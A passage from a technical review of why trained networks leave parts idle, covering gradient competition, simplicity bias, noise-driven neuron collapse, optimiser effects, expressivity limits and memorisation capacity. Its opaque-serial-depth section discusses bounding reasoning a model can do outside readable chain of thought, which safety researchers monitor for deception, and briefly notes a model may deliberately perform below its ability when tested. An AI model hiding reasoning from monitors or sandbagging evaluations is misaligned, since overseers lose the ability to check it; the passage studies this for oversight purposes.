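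A network with four weights is enough to show this. It has two parallel paths, and each multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. The inputs have strengths $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.5$, the network adds the results, and the target output is 1. With $u = ab$ for each path, the remaining error is

$$e = 1 - u_1 - 0.5\,u_2.$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $a$ grows at the rate $s\,b\,e$ and $b$ at the rate $s\,a\,e$. All four weights start at 0.01, so $a$ and $b$ stay equal within each path, and their product follows

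$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\,s\,u\,e.$$

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) introduced this way of following the product of two weights.

Both products start at 0.0001 and share the same error $e$. The growth rate in proportion to size is $2e$ for the first path and $e$ for the second. So whenever the first product has grown by a factor of $F$, the second has grown by $\sqrt{F}$. The first needs to grow about 10,000-fold to reach the target, and in that time the second grows only 100-fold, to about 0.01. More precisely,

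$$u_2 = 0.01\sqrt{u_1}, \qquad u_1 + 0.5\,u_2 = 1,$$

which gives $u_1 \approx 0.995$ and $u_2 \approx 0.010$. The first path supplies 99.5% of the output and the second 0.5%.

The second path could have reached the target alone, with $u_2 = 2$. It would have taken about 10 units of time to get halfway there, compared with 4.6 for the first path. In the trained network, however, the second path is too weak to serve as a backup, and the output falls to 0.005 without the first path.

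The result depends heavily on how training goes:

| Change to the example | Share of the output from the first path |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| All weights start at 0.5 | 78% |
| Each path has one weight instead of two | 80% |
| First path switched off for the first 15 units of time | 0.01% |

With one weight per path, the weight grows at the rate $s\,e$ whatever its size, so a lead does not compound. It does compound with two weights per path, because the path that is ahead grows faster. The last row shows how much early training matters. There, the weaker path has reduced the error to 0.6% by the time the first path switches on, so the first path has almost nothing left to learn from.

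Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out the general case for linear networks in which gates open different paths for different inputs. The error that drives path $p$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(p) = \Sigma^{yx}(p) - \sum_j W_j\, \Sigma^{x}(j, p).$$

The first term is the correlation between the path's input and the target. The sum subtracts what every path $j$ to the same output already supplies, but only to the extent that the inputs of $j$ and $p$ are correlated. If two paths have uncorrelated inputs, or are never open at the same time, $\Sigma^x(j,p)$ is zero and neither reduces the error left for the other. Competition should therefore leave parts idle only where their information overlaps. This can explain why some networks use nearly all of their parts, since parts that supply different information each have their own error to reduce.

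Saxe and colleagues also found that weights on many paths learn faster, because they receive an error signal from each. This gives shared parts an advantage over specialised ones.

The paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this kind of competition "gradient starvation". One of its experiments made all the dog pictures in a training set brighter and all the cat pictures darker. Results on unaltered pictures showed that the trained network relied only on brightness.

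*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network of 500 hidden neurons trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not change this. Neither did Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight.

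Other work confirms that a head start matters. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), temporarily weakening the input to one of two pathways let the other take over the feature, much as the open eye takes over in animals that have one eye covered early in life. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), whether one pathway finishes learning before the other begins depends on how unevenly the starting weights are divided between the layers of each pathway.

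The evidence for competition between mechanisms is strong in small networks, where researchers can solve the equations. It is less direct for language models, but the converted transformers fit this explanation well. Their window attention worked from the start, and the linear branch improved when researchers sometimes switched the window off during training.

### Simple solutions from small weights

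Networks that start with very small weights often learn in stages, with long plateaus between sudden improvements. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer one theory of this behavior for several kinds of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if it needs few units, where a unit can be a neuron, an attention head or a filter in an image network.

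Part of the theory is that gradient descent preserves some patterns in a network's weights. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many architectures, a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient and stays at zero. A wide network can therefore behave exactly like a narrow one. The best solution for the narrow network is also a point where the wide network's gradient is zero. This point is usually a saddle, where the error can still fall in some directions.

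The theory also explains why training passes close to these points. In a simplified form of attention without softmax, the size $v$ of a head grows roughly like

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2.$$

If two heads start at values of 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1, so an 11% lead has become a twelvefold one. The network now works almost as if it had a single head, and the loss levels off until another head starts to grow. Once the heads in use have removed the error, nothing makes the remaining ones grow.

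In linear networks, all the units grow together, but in one direction at a time, which gives weight matrices of low rank. If the weights start at about $\epsilon$, then by the time the strongest direction reaches 1, a weaker one has reached about

$$\epsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $s_2/s_1 = 0.5$, this is 0.1, the same as the final size of the weights on the losing path in the example above. So competition and the preference for simple solutions are partly the same process. The error signal determines when growth stops, and the small starting weights make early leads compound.

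*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which training can leave the starting point near zero. In the best such direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other in that layer. This proves only a mild preference for low rank, since the guaranteed factor at layer 16 is just 2.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the theory fails for networks with large random starting weights, which generally don't learn in stages, and probably also for networks whose neurons use $\tanh$. Patil and colleagues set the starting weights by a standard method that does not make them tiny, which may be why their networks used almost every neuron on a task that needed five. The analysis of training also covers only two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that deep networks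 with skip connections might start using layers one at a time, which would fit the results on removing late layers.

Weight decay can complete what small starting weights begin. With decay of strength $\lambda$, each weight in the two-path example changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (s\,e - \lambda)\,a.$$

The first path stops growing when $e = \lambda$. At that point, the second path's push of $0.5\lambda$ is weaker than weight decay's pull of $\lambda$, so the path shrinks towards zero. Without weight decay, it would have kept its 0.5% share.

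### Noise that pulls neurons together

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. These estimates are noisy, and *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the noise can remove neurons. It draws a network towards the same two states that gradient descent cannot leave, in which a neuron has zero weights or two neurons are identical.

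Close to such a state, the noise shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so it acts like multiplying that distance by a random factor. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind gives $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so after 50 of each the weight has shrunk to about 0.5% of its starting size. The average factor is 1.05, so the average weight across many runs still grows, but this is because a few runs draw unusually many 1.5s and become enormous, while a typical run goes to zero.

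The continuous version is

$$d\theta = \mu\,\theta\,dt + \zeta\,\theta\,dB,$$

where $\mu$ is the average growth rate of the weight $\theta$, $B$ is a random walk and $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise. The logarithm of $\theta$ then drifts at the rate $\mu - \zeta^2/2$. If $\zeta^2/2$ is larger than $\mu$, the weight collapses to zero even though the average gradient pushes it away from zero. In a model of a single neuron, Chen and colleagues find that collapse occurs when the learning rate and the noise are large relative to the signal in the data.

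Collapse appeared in two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Many of their layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. Staying at a high rate for longer before lowering it also left fewer, and test accuracy after the drop was higher. The results for batch size fit the theory less well. Smaller batches should cause more collapse because they produce noisier gradients, but the effect varied in complicated ways.

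Ablating one neuron at a time would miss much of this collapse, because identical neurons can each look necessary, as the two distance neurons do in the taxi example.

Later papers prove stronger versions for simple networks. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) shows that label noise drives all the neurons of certain two-layer networks to a single vector. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that noisy training collapses the incoming weights of ReLU neurons onto a limited number of directions. The process may also be hard to reverse. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes an earlier result that SGD noise does not let a weight matrix in a deep linear network jump from a lower rank to a higher one.

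Large language models are usually trained with Adam or similar methods, so it matters whether collapse also happens under these methods. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, derive a condition under which Adam, with or without weight decay, would trap pairs of neurons close together. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the condition held at 50% to 62% of the points they checked. Neurons moved closer together for long stretches, but occasional instabilities in training restarted the process. This suggests that Adam also pulls neurons together, though not all the time. Nobody has yet measured this effect in a large model.

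Ramachandran and Sra also found that the architecture affects how neurons merge. They used the same units to build a binary-tree network and a flat layer. With 32 units, the tree ended as a single cluster in 47% of runs, sometimes because two halves merged at once. In the flat layer, units merged one at a time and ended in two clusters.

Noise can also keep layers busy when they have nothing to do. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained networks with skip connections to return their input unchanged, using labels with random errors. In one dimension, the network is

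$$f(x) = (1 + w_2)(1 + w_1)\,x.$$

Setting both weights to zero solves the task, but so does any pair for which $(1 + w_1)(1 + w_2) = 1$, such as factors of 2 and ½. All these solutions have the same average error. SGD nevertheless drifts among them towards the solution with the smallest gradient noise, which is proportional to

$$(1 + w_1)^2 + \frac{1}{(1 + w_1)^2}.$$

If two factors multiply to 1, the sum of their squares is 4.25 when the first factor is 2, and reaches its minimum of 2 when the first factor is 1 or −1. With 16 dimensions and equal noise in each, many solutions tie for the minimum. The first layer then learned approximately a rotation or reflection of its input, and the second layer undid it. When the label noise differed between dimensions, the first layer stretched each dimension in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance, and the second layer reversed the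 stretch. A dimension with 16 times the variance was therefore stretched twice as much. Weight decay brought each layer closer to leaving its input unchanged, but the theory predicts that no finite amount would make the layers do so exactly.

Arditi and colleagues then replaced each weight matrix $W$ with a product $AB$ of two matrices of the same size. The network could still compute exactly the same functions, but this time both layers collapsed towards zero without any weight decay. The gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, and the gradient for $B$ contains $A$, so at zero the noise disappears entirely. Collapse also occurred in blocks of the form

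$$h + A\,\text{ReLU}(Bh),$$

which resemble the neuron blocks of a transformer.

The same function can leave a layer active or idle, depending on how the designers parameterize its weights. This result comes from small models trained with plain SGD at a constant learning rate, and it is unknown whether the effect contributes to idle layers in language models.

### Spare parts and lottery tickets

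A part can also be useful during training and unnecessary afterwards. The best-known argument for this is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. In small image networks, this produced subnetworks that had less than a fifth of the full network's weights but performed as well. The same subnetworks did worse when they were trained from new random starting values.

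According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains many possible subnetworks, and some happen to start with favourable weights. A bigger network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to include one of these. Most of the other weights would then be dispensable after training, although nobody could have known at the start which ones.

Later studies suggested that lucky starting values matter less than the hypothesis claimed. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that the original values gave no advantage when training used a higher learning rate, and that many pruned architectures trained equally well from fresh random weights. Frankle, Carbin and others later found that in larger networks, resetting the weights to their starting values usually fails, but resetting them to values from slightly later in training works. Some of what makes a winning ticket therefore develops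 early in training.

A newer version of the argument concerns attention heads. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained transformers on two artificial tasks in which heads had to find the right tokens to attend to. More heads consistently lowered the final loss. The paper's hypothesis is that each head searches independently. If each had a 10% chance of finding the pattern, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

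$$1 - 0.9^{8} \approx 57\%$$

with 8 heads and 97% with 32. A network with one successful head might then have little use for the other 31. Extra parts did not always help, however, since deeper models did worse on one of the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' theory also predicts that spare heads speed up learning. With more heads, the gaps between their random starting sizes are smaller, which shortens the plateaus. Their simulations of simplified attention confirmed this. In fully connected linear networks, additional neurons made little difference once there were enough to learn every direction.

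Several results described earlier also suggest that spare parts can help a network train. Wild and Anderson's narrower model did substantially worse than their wide one, even though they could drop the wide model's silent neurons. HRM's refinement loop helped mostly during training. But spare parts are not always necessary. Patil and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of only three and two neurons, the minimum for their task. They could also remove neurons and then connections from wide networks in repeated rounds, retraining each time, until the structure resembled that of the task.

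Good evidence shows that extra parts often help training. This explains why a network with idle parts can be better than a smaller one without them, but not why those parts are idle.

### Changing how training uses its parts

If training determines which parts of a network stay idle, a different training method should be able to bring them into use. According to *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), parallel pathways tend towards a winner-takes-all outcome under gradient flow, but gradient descent with large steps spreads the features across them again.

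Two equal paths with three weights each show how a large step size can prevent training from settling on a single path. If one path produces the whole output, its weights are all 1, and the curvature of the loss at that solution is 3. If each path produces half, the weights are all 0.79 and the curvature is 2.4. Gradient descent can settle only where the step size times the curvature is below 2. With a step size of 0.75, the product is 2.25 for the one-path solution and 1.8 for the balanced one, so only the balanced solution is stable.

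Changing the network can also keep it from collapsing to a low-rank solution. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) trained four-layer networks on handwritten digits. With ordinary weight decay, the networks reached low-rank solutions, which were much less accurate when the decay was strong. Modifying the networks so that neurons in the same layer were no longer interchangeable removed the states that trapped the networks during training. The modified networks avoided the collapse and performed better.

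The choice of optimiser also affects how evenly training uses the available mechanisms. Muon, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, takes the update matrix that gradient descent would apply and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, so weak directions move as fast as strong ones. In the two-path example, a simplified Muon moves all four weights at the same speed. Both products reach ⅔, and the first path supplies 67% of the output instead of 99.5%.

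Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, prove a similar difference for attention heads in a simplified model, where gradient descent learns the heads one at a time and simplified Muon learns them all at once. They also trained a small transformer with two heads per layer to continue sequences that count round a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The SGD model relied more on one head, while the Muon model used both more equally. On steps of −2, which were not in the training data, the SGD model did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the Muon model did poorly.

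In another of their tasks, several sources of input and output shared one hidden layer. SGD found a solution of rank 4, the minimum for the task, which also worked for combinations of source and output that were absent from training. Simplified Muon used many more directions and memorised the training combinations. In both cases, the network that used less of its capacity learned the more general rule.

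Muon may not have this effect everywhere. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) compared it with Adam in four-layer networks. With gradients calculated in the usual way, Muon raised the networks' effective rank by only 5% to 16%, and most of these differences were not statistically significant. The paper did not measure how many heads or neurons they used.

Learning one thing at a time helps in some cases and hurts in others. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position gave away the answer, then tested them on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned the digits first and did better than Muon. When it was bright, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better because it learned the digits alongside the pixel.

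## What architecture can and cannot tell us about capability

An architecture alone cannot show what a trained model does, because the choice of optimiser can change how many attention heads the network relies on. It can still show that some behaviours are impossible and others possible. A cubic curve, for example, changes direction at most twice, so it cannot follow a wave with five peaks, whatever its coefficients. It can follow an S-shape with suitable coefficients, but a cubic fitted to points on a straight line will be straight.

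A claim about a neural network's capability can mean that no setting of the weights can do a task, that some setting can, or that a particular trained model does. A proof that a task is impossible still holds when parts of the network are idle, because it covers every setting of the weights, including those that leave parts unused. A proof that suitable weights exist also holds, but training may not find them. Only tests of the trained model can establish what it does, and only for the inputs tested.

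### Limits that hold for every setting of the weights

Parity is a well-known example of a task that transformers cannot fully solve in one pass. The task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Hahn proved in 2020 that self-attention models cannot do this for strings of arbitrary length. The proof assumes bounded activations and a limit on how steeply the output can change with the input.

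If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ symbols, changing one symbol moves the head's average by $1/n$, which is 0.1 for ten symbols and 0.001 for a thousand. The correct answer still flips every time, so as the input gets longer, the rest of the network has to turn smaller and smaller differences into opposite answers. Beyond some length this is impossible, because there is a limit on how steeply the network's output can change.

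The proof does not rule out a transformer learning parity for strings of 20 symbols. Nor does it apply to a model that writes "odd" or "even" after each symbol, because each pass then only has to combine the previous answer with the next symbol. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists depth, width, numerical precision, positional encoding and input length among the factors that determine what a transformer can compute. An impossibility result is therefore useful only if a real model meets its assumptions.

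### Solutions that exist but are hard to learn

Some tasks are easy to solve with hand-picked weights but hard to learn. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) tested this with a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this language with any number of symbols, even if its vectors have only two entries, but the language became harder to learn as the number of symbols grew. The paper attributes this to the model's last step, which turns a vector of $D$ numbers into $V$ scores, one per symbol. During training, the errors in those $V$ scores are reduced to $D$ numbers before they reach the rest of the network, which discards information when $D$ is much smaller than $V$.

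The training data can also determine which solution a model learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can do this exactly if the graph's diameter is at most $3^L$. The diameter is the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two connected points. The limit is 9 links for two layers and 27 for three.

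A model learns the exact method if most of its training graphs are within this limit. Larger graphs push it towards a shortcut based on how many links each point has. When Ye and colleagues left out the oversized graphs, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact method. Knowing the architecture's limit helped them choose the training data, even though they could not have predicted from the limit alone what the model would learn.

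The order of training matters as well. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) analyses a small transformer trained to recognise whether a string contains a certain symbol. For some choices of symbol, updating the attention weights once and then training the output layer provably fails. Training either part alone also fails, but training the output layer both before and after the attention update works.

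*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many strings on which no change to a single symbol affects the output. Parity has no such strings, and neither does FIRST, a function whose answer depends only on the first symbol, because changing that symbol always changes the answer. The paper concludes that both functions are unlearnable for long enough inputs. However, many heads in trained language models put nearly all their attention on the first token, so "long enough" may be longer than ordinary text.

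### Opaque serial depth

Developers and safety researchers read language models' written reasoning to check for signs of deception or other unwanted behaviour. These checks are more reliable if a model cannot do much reasoning without writing it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through readable text.

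A model can be described as a circuit of simple operations called gates. A gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Operations that do not depend on each other can run side by side, so they do not add to the depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes three levels of gates, because the first level produces four sums, the second two and the third one. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up.

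The same function can have many circuits, so the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P).$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function $f_\theta$ as the network, and $P$ is any path through it. Without the size restriction, a table listing the output for every possible input would count as a circuit. The opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between one piece of readable text and the next. In an ordinary transformer, that stretch is the single pass that produces a token.

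Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

| Part | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four products in two levels, apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four products in two levels | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of the obvious circuit instead. The true depth cannot be greater than this, but it can be much smaller. In the example, the whole network is a function of one number whose graph is made of straight pieces. The definition allows any such function as a single gate, so the true depth is 1, not 9. Language models take thousands of numbers as input, so this particular shortcut does not work for them.

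They calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Each layer adds 170 to 190 steps, many of them for long sums. The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds just 8 steps to the 1B model.

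Changes in architecture can have much larger effects. A recurrent state lets information move from token to token without becoming text, so the bound grows with the length of the text. Latent reasoning steps multiply the depth of a single pass by the number of steps. If a model can repeatedly read and rewrite a memory that people can't read and that persists between conversations, the model's size and the text length no longer give a bound.

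### How far a model can fall below its bound

Near-identity layers can leave a model far below its bound. If the last 31 layers of Gemma 3 27B returned their input exactly, they could be left out of the circuit, and the bound would fall from 11,662 to about 5,860.

Layers that work independently can have almost the same effect. Suppose those 31 layers each made a correction based only on the output of layer 31. A circuit could compute all the corrections in parallel and add them to the residual stream in five more levels. The second half of the model would then need about 200 steps instead of 5,800, and the whole model about 6,060. The second half of Llama 3.1 70B seems to come fairly close to this.

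Real layers only approximate this, so the lower figures are not valid bounds for them. The circuit has to compute the same function as the model, and a layer that changes the residual stream by 1% is still part of that function. Estimates of effective depth therefore describe how much of its depth a model uses, but they cannot replace the bound.

The gap between the computation an architecture allows and what the trained network uses can be even larger in models with loops or latent steps. Coconut's latent steps multiply the bound on its computation, but it solved its graph task almost as well with those steps deleted. Running a looped block four times quadruples its depth, but improved text prediction only about as much as having 1.9 separate blocks.

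Measurements on a trained model can sometimes justify a lower bound. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text all at once and revises it up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on tokens as well as vectors that people cannot read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) reports a bound of 608,016 for the model, 28.6 times the bound for the Gemma 4 model it is based on.

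Engels and colleagues then restricted each vector to information about the eight most likely tokens at its position. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. If the restricted states count as readable, each revision starts from a readable state, and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. However, late in the process many of the eight tokens were arbitrary, because the model was already confident in one of them. They also warn that further training could make the states of similar models harder to read.

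### A measure that can be settled before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which parts of a computation count as readable. One test they suggest is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those parts alone, but this requires a trained model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a version that depends only on the architecture, the training plan and how developers intend to run the model. Text counts as a readable break in the computation if it meets three conditions:

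- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand.
- It consists only of tokens whose meanings come from that early training, with no added vectors or new symbols.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for another kind of data.

Ordinary written reasoning meets these conditions even if later training has garbled it. Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, despite the results of Engels and colleagues, because its vectors do not meet the conditions.

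Their rules also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and texts of $S$ tokens, they estimate

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$. A more careful count gives 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 above. The automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published gives 5,728 for the same model. Depths are therefore comparable only if the same rules produced them, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

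A bound based on architecture alone can be preferable to a measure of which layers a model uses, because a developer deciding whether to train a model has nothing to measure yet. Once the model exists, it is hard to test what it can do without written reasoning. If researchers only prompt it, it may perform below its ability, deliberately or not, while heavy fine-tuning may teach it something new. The bound avoids these problems, and it stays valid if later training puts idle layers to use.

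Counting steps without considering what they are for can also be misleading. In each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a procedure for rescaling 16 numbers runs twice and adds 100 steps each time, or 12,200 steps over 61 layers. Without the rescaling, the model's longest path is 25% shorter. The procedure has no learned weights, so it cannot do sophisticated reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the inclusion of these steps a flaw in their definition.

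A depth bound rules out a task only if someone can prove that the task needs more steps, and such proofs rarely exist for practical problems. Depth bounds are more useful for comparing architectures. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. In these models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights, so 16 times as many active weights would only double it. Taking 1,000 latent steps before writing would increase a model's depth a thousandfold, though how much of that depth the model used would still depend on training.

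### How many bits a weight can store

The number of weights sets a similar limit on how much information a model can store. A weight saved in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits, however the model is trained, and networks store much less than that in practice.

In 2016, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random inputs. With $b$ examples and a share $p$ of correct answers, the stored information is

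$$I = b\,\big(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big).$$

If a network with 1,000 weights gets 95% of 7,000 labels right, it has stored about 5,000 bits, or 5 bits per weight. A network that only guessed would get half the labels right and would have stored zero bits.

Collins and colleagues found that recurrent networks could store about 5 bits per weight on average, with little variation between six designs, including LSTMs and simple networks without gates. The simple networks could store slightly more than the gated ones but were far harder to train. Collins and colleagues concluded that many earlier comparisons between these designs had measured how well the networks trained rather than how much they could store.

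More recently, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that transformers can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. They measured memorisation by how many fewer bits it takes to write down the data with the model's predictions than without them. If a random string takes 100 bits alone and 10 with the model's help, the model has memorised 90 bits. A model's capacity is the level at which this total stops rising as the dataset grows.

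In models with between 80,000 and 7 million weights, training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the number format did not limit how much they stored. The 3.6 bits per weight is not a hard limit, since a better training method might let models store more.

Estimates of how much a transformer can store depend heavily on the experiment. One estimate is about 3.6 bits per weight, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of small transformers, with random labels, and found about 0.78. A million weights would hold about 450 kilobytes at the higher figure and 98 at the lower one. Multiplying either figure by the number of weights in a large language model is therefore a risky way to estimate how much the model knows.

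Idle attention heads affect estimates of capability based on the number of weights less than one might expect. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) argues that when many heads contribute little, a model's effective number of weights is far below its nominal size. But in Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 1,024 heads has only about a million weights of its own, so a quarter of them would account for about 270 million weights, or 3% of the total.

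Researchers can also estimate a model's size from its answers to factual questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models up to 1,400 such questions, many about obscure facts such as the year a small museum opened. A model cannot work out such facts, so it must have stored them to answer correctly. Across 93 open-weight models, the share of correct answers rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights, which explained 91% of the variation in scores. The resulting size estimates are rough, with a 90% prediction interval of about a factor of three in either direction.

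In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted factual knowledge better than the number active on each token. This may be because rarely chosen experts store facts that few texts require. Newer models did not know significantly more facts than older ones of the same size, although small models became much better at reasoning over the same period, according to other work that Li discusses. The number of weights is therefore a much better guide to how many facts a model knows than to how well it reasons.

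### Putting idle parts to use

A model could also do more than it does with the parts it uses today. Sometimes new inputs are enough to activate an idle part, as with the Llama 2 head that was active on code but not on Wikipedia text. Other parts need further training, like the linear branch in the converted Mistral-7B, which the model came to rely on after training with window dropout. The Mistral result is some of the most direct evidence that training can make a model depend on a part it had ignored.

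Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, tried to revive idle heads directly. In BLOOM, a family of language models, between 31% and 44% of heads gave most of their attention to the first token. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, Schallon randomized these heads' query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero so that they would do no damage at first, and trained only those heads. Out of 384 heads, the number that gave the first token no more than half of their attention rose from 242 to 379. Training without the random restart revived none after 15 passes through the data.

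Passing the test does not prove that the revived heads were useful, because a head with random weights already spreads its attention widely and could pass without learning anything. After the model was trained on web text, its perplexity on unseen text from the same source improved from 32.4 to 29.3, but its perplexity on a dozen other passages worsened from 21.5 to 29.6. The improvement might also have come from the additional training rather than from the revived heads. Testing this would require giving the same training to a copy of the model without those heads.

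Schallon's explanation for the collapse is also doubtful. BLOOM lowers a head's attention scores by a penalty proportional to each token's distance, and the rate differs between heads. Schallon attributes the collapse to steep penalties, but by the formula in the paper, the affected heads have the mildest ones. At a distance of 500 tokens, the last of 16 heads loses about 2 points from its score, while the first loses over 350. The collapsed heads may be the ones that can still attend to the first token from far away.

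Reinforcement learning may spread a model's computation over more of its parts. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity*, compared models of about 7 billion weights before and after such training. They estimated the importance of every connection between blocks from gradients, using the approximation

$$\Delta L \approx -\,\nabla_H L \cdot O,$$

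where $O$ is what one block contributes to the input $H$ of another and $\Delta L$ is the change in loss if that contribution is removed.

On one set of mathematics problems, the average importance of connections in DeepSeek-Math rose by 4% to 19%, depending on how much of each answer the researchers analysed. On another set, it fell slightly in three of four comparisons. In a second model, Mistral, it rose on both sets. A model trained on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers showed no consistent increase. These changes in estimated importance are modest, and the researchers did not test whether parts that had been dispensable became necessary.

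Hu and colleagues found that reasoning training did not increase effective depth. This does not contradict the reinforcement learning results, because the models they studied learned from another model's written answers, and because a model could also spread its computation over more connections without using more layers.

Some developers already treat little-used neurons as spare capacity. In *NeuPAT*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a language model to understand images without damaging its text skills. They measured how strongly each neuron contributed on text and on images. During training, they froze the neurons that mattered only for text, limited how much the neurons that mattered for both could change, and let all the others learn freely, including "reserve" neurons that contributed little to either.

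The model's average on 11 language tests fell from 49.0 to 43.9 with ordinary training, but was 49.1 with this method. Image test scores were almost the same with this method as with ordinary training (61.1 and 61.0). The reserve neurons may have helped the model learn about images, but the neurons that already responded to images could also change during training, so these averages do not show what the reserve neurons added.

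### What a careful estimate would report

An estimate of a model's capability should keep the architecture's limits separate from measurements of the trained model, because different changes make each out of date.

| What to report | Details to include | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on depth or storage | Counting rules, text length, number of passes | Additional passes, latent steps or opaque memory |
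| Evidence that training can find a solution | Training data, optimiser, number of runs | Different data or a different order of training |
| Measured performance and use of parts | Inputs tested, replacement values in ablations | New inputs or fine-tuning |
| Performance after attempts to put idle parts to use | Training budget, results of a comparison model | A larger budget or a random restart |

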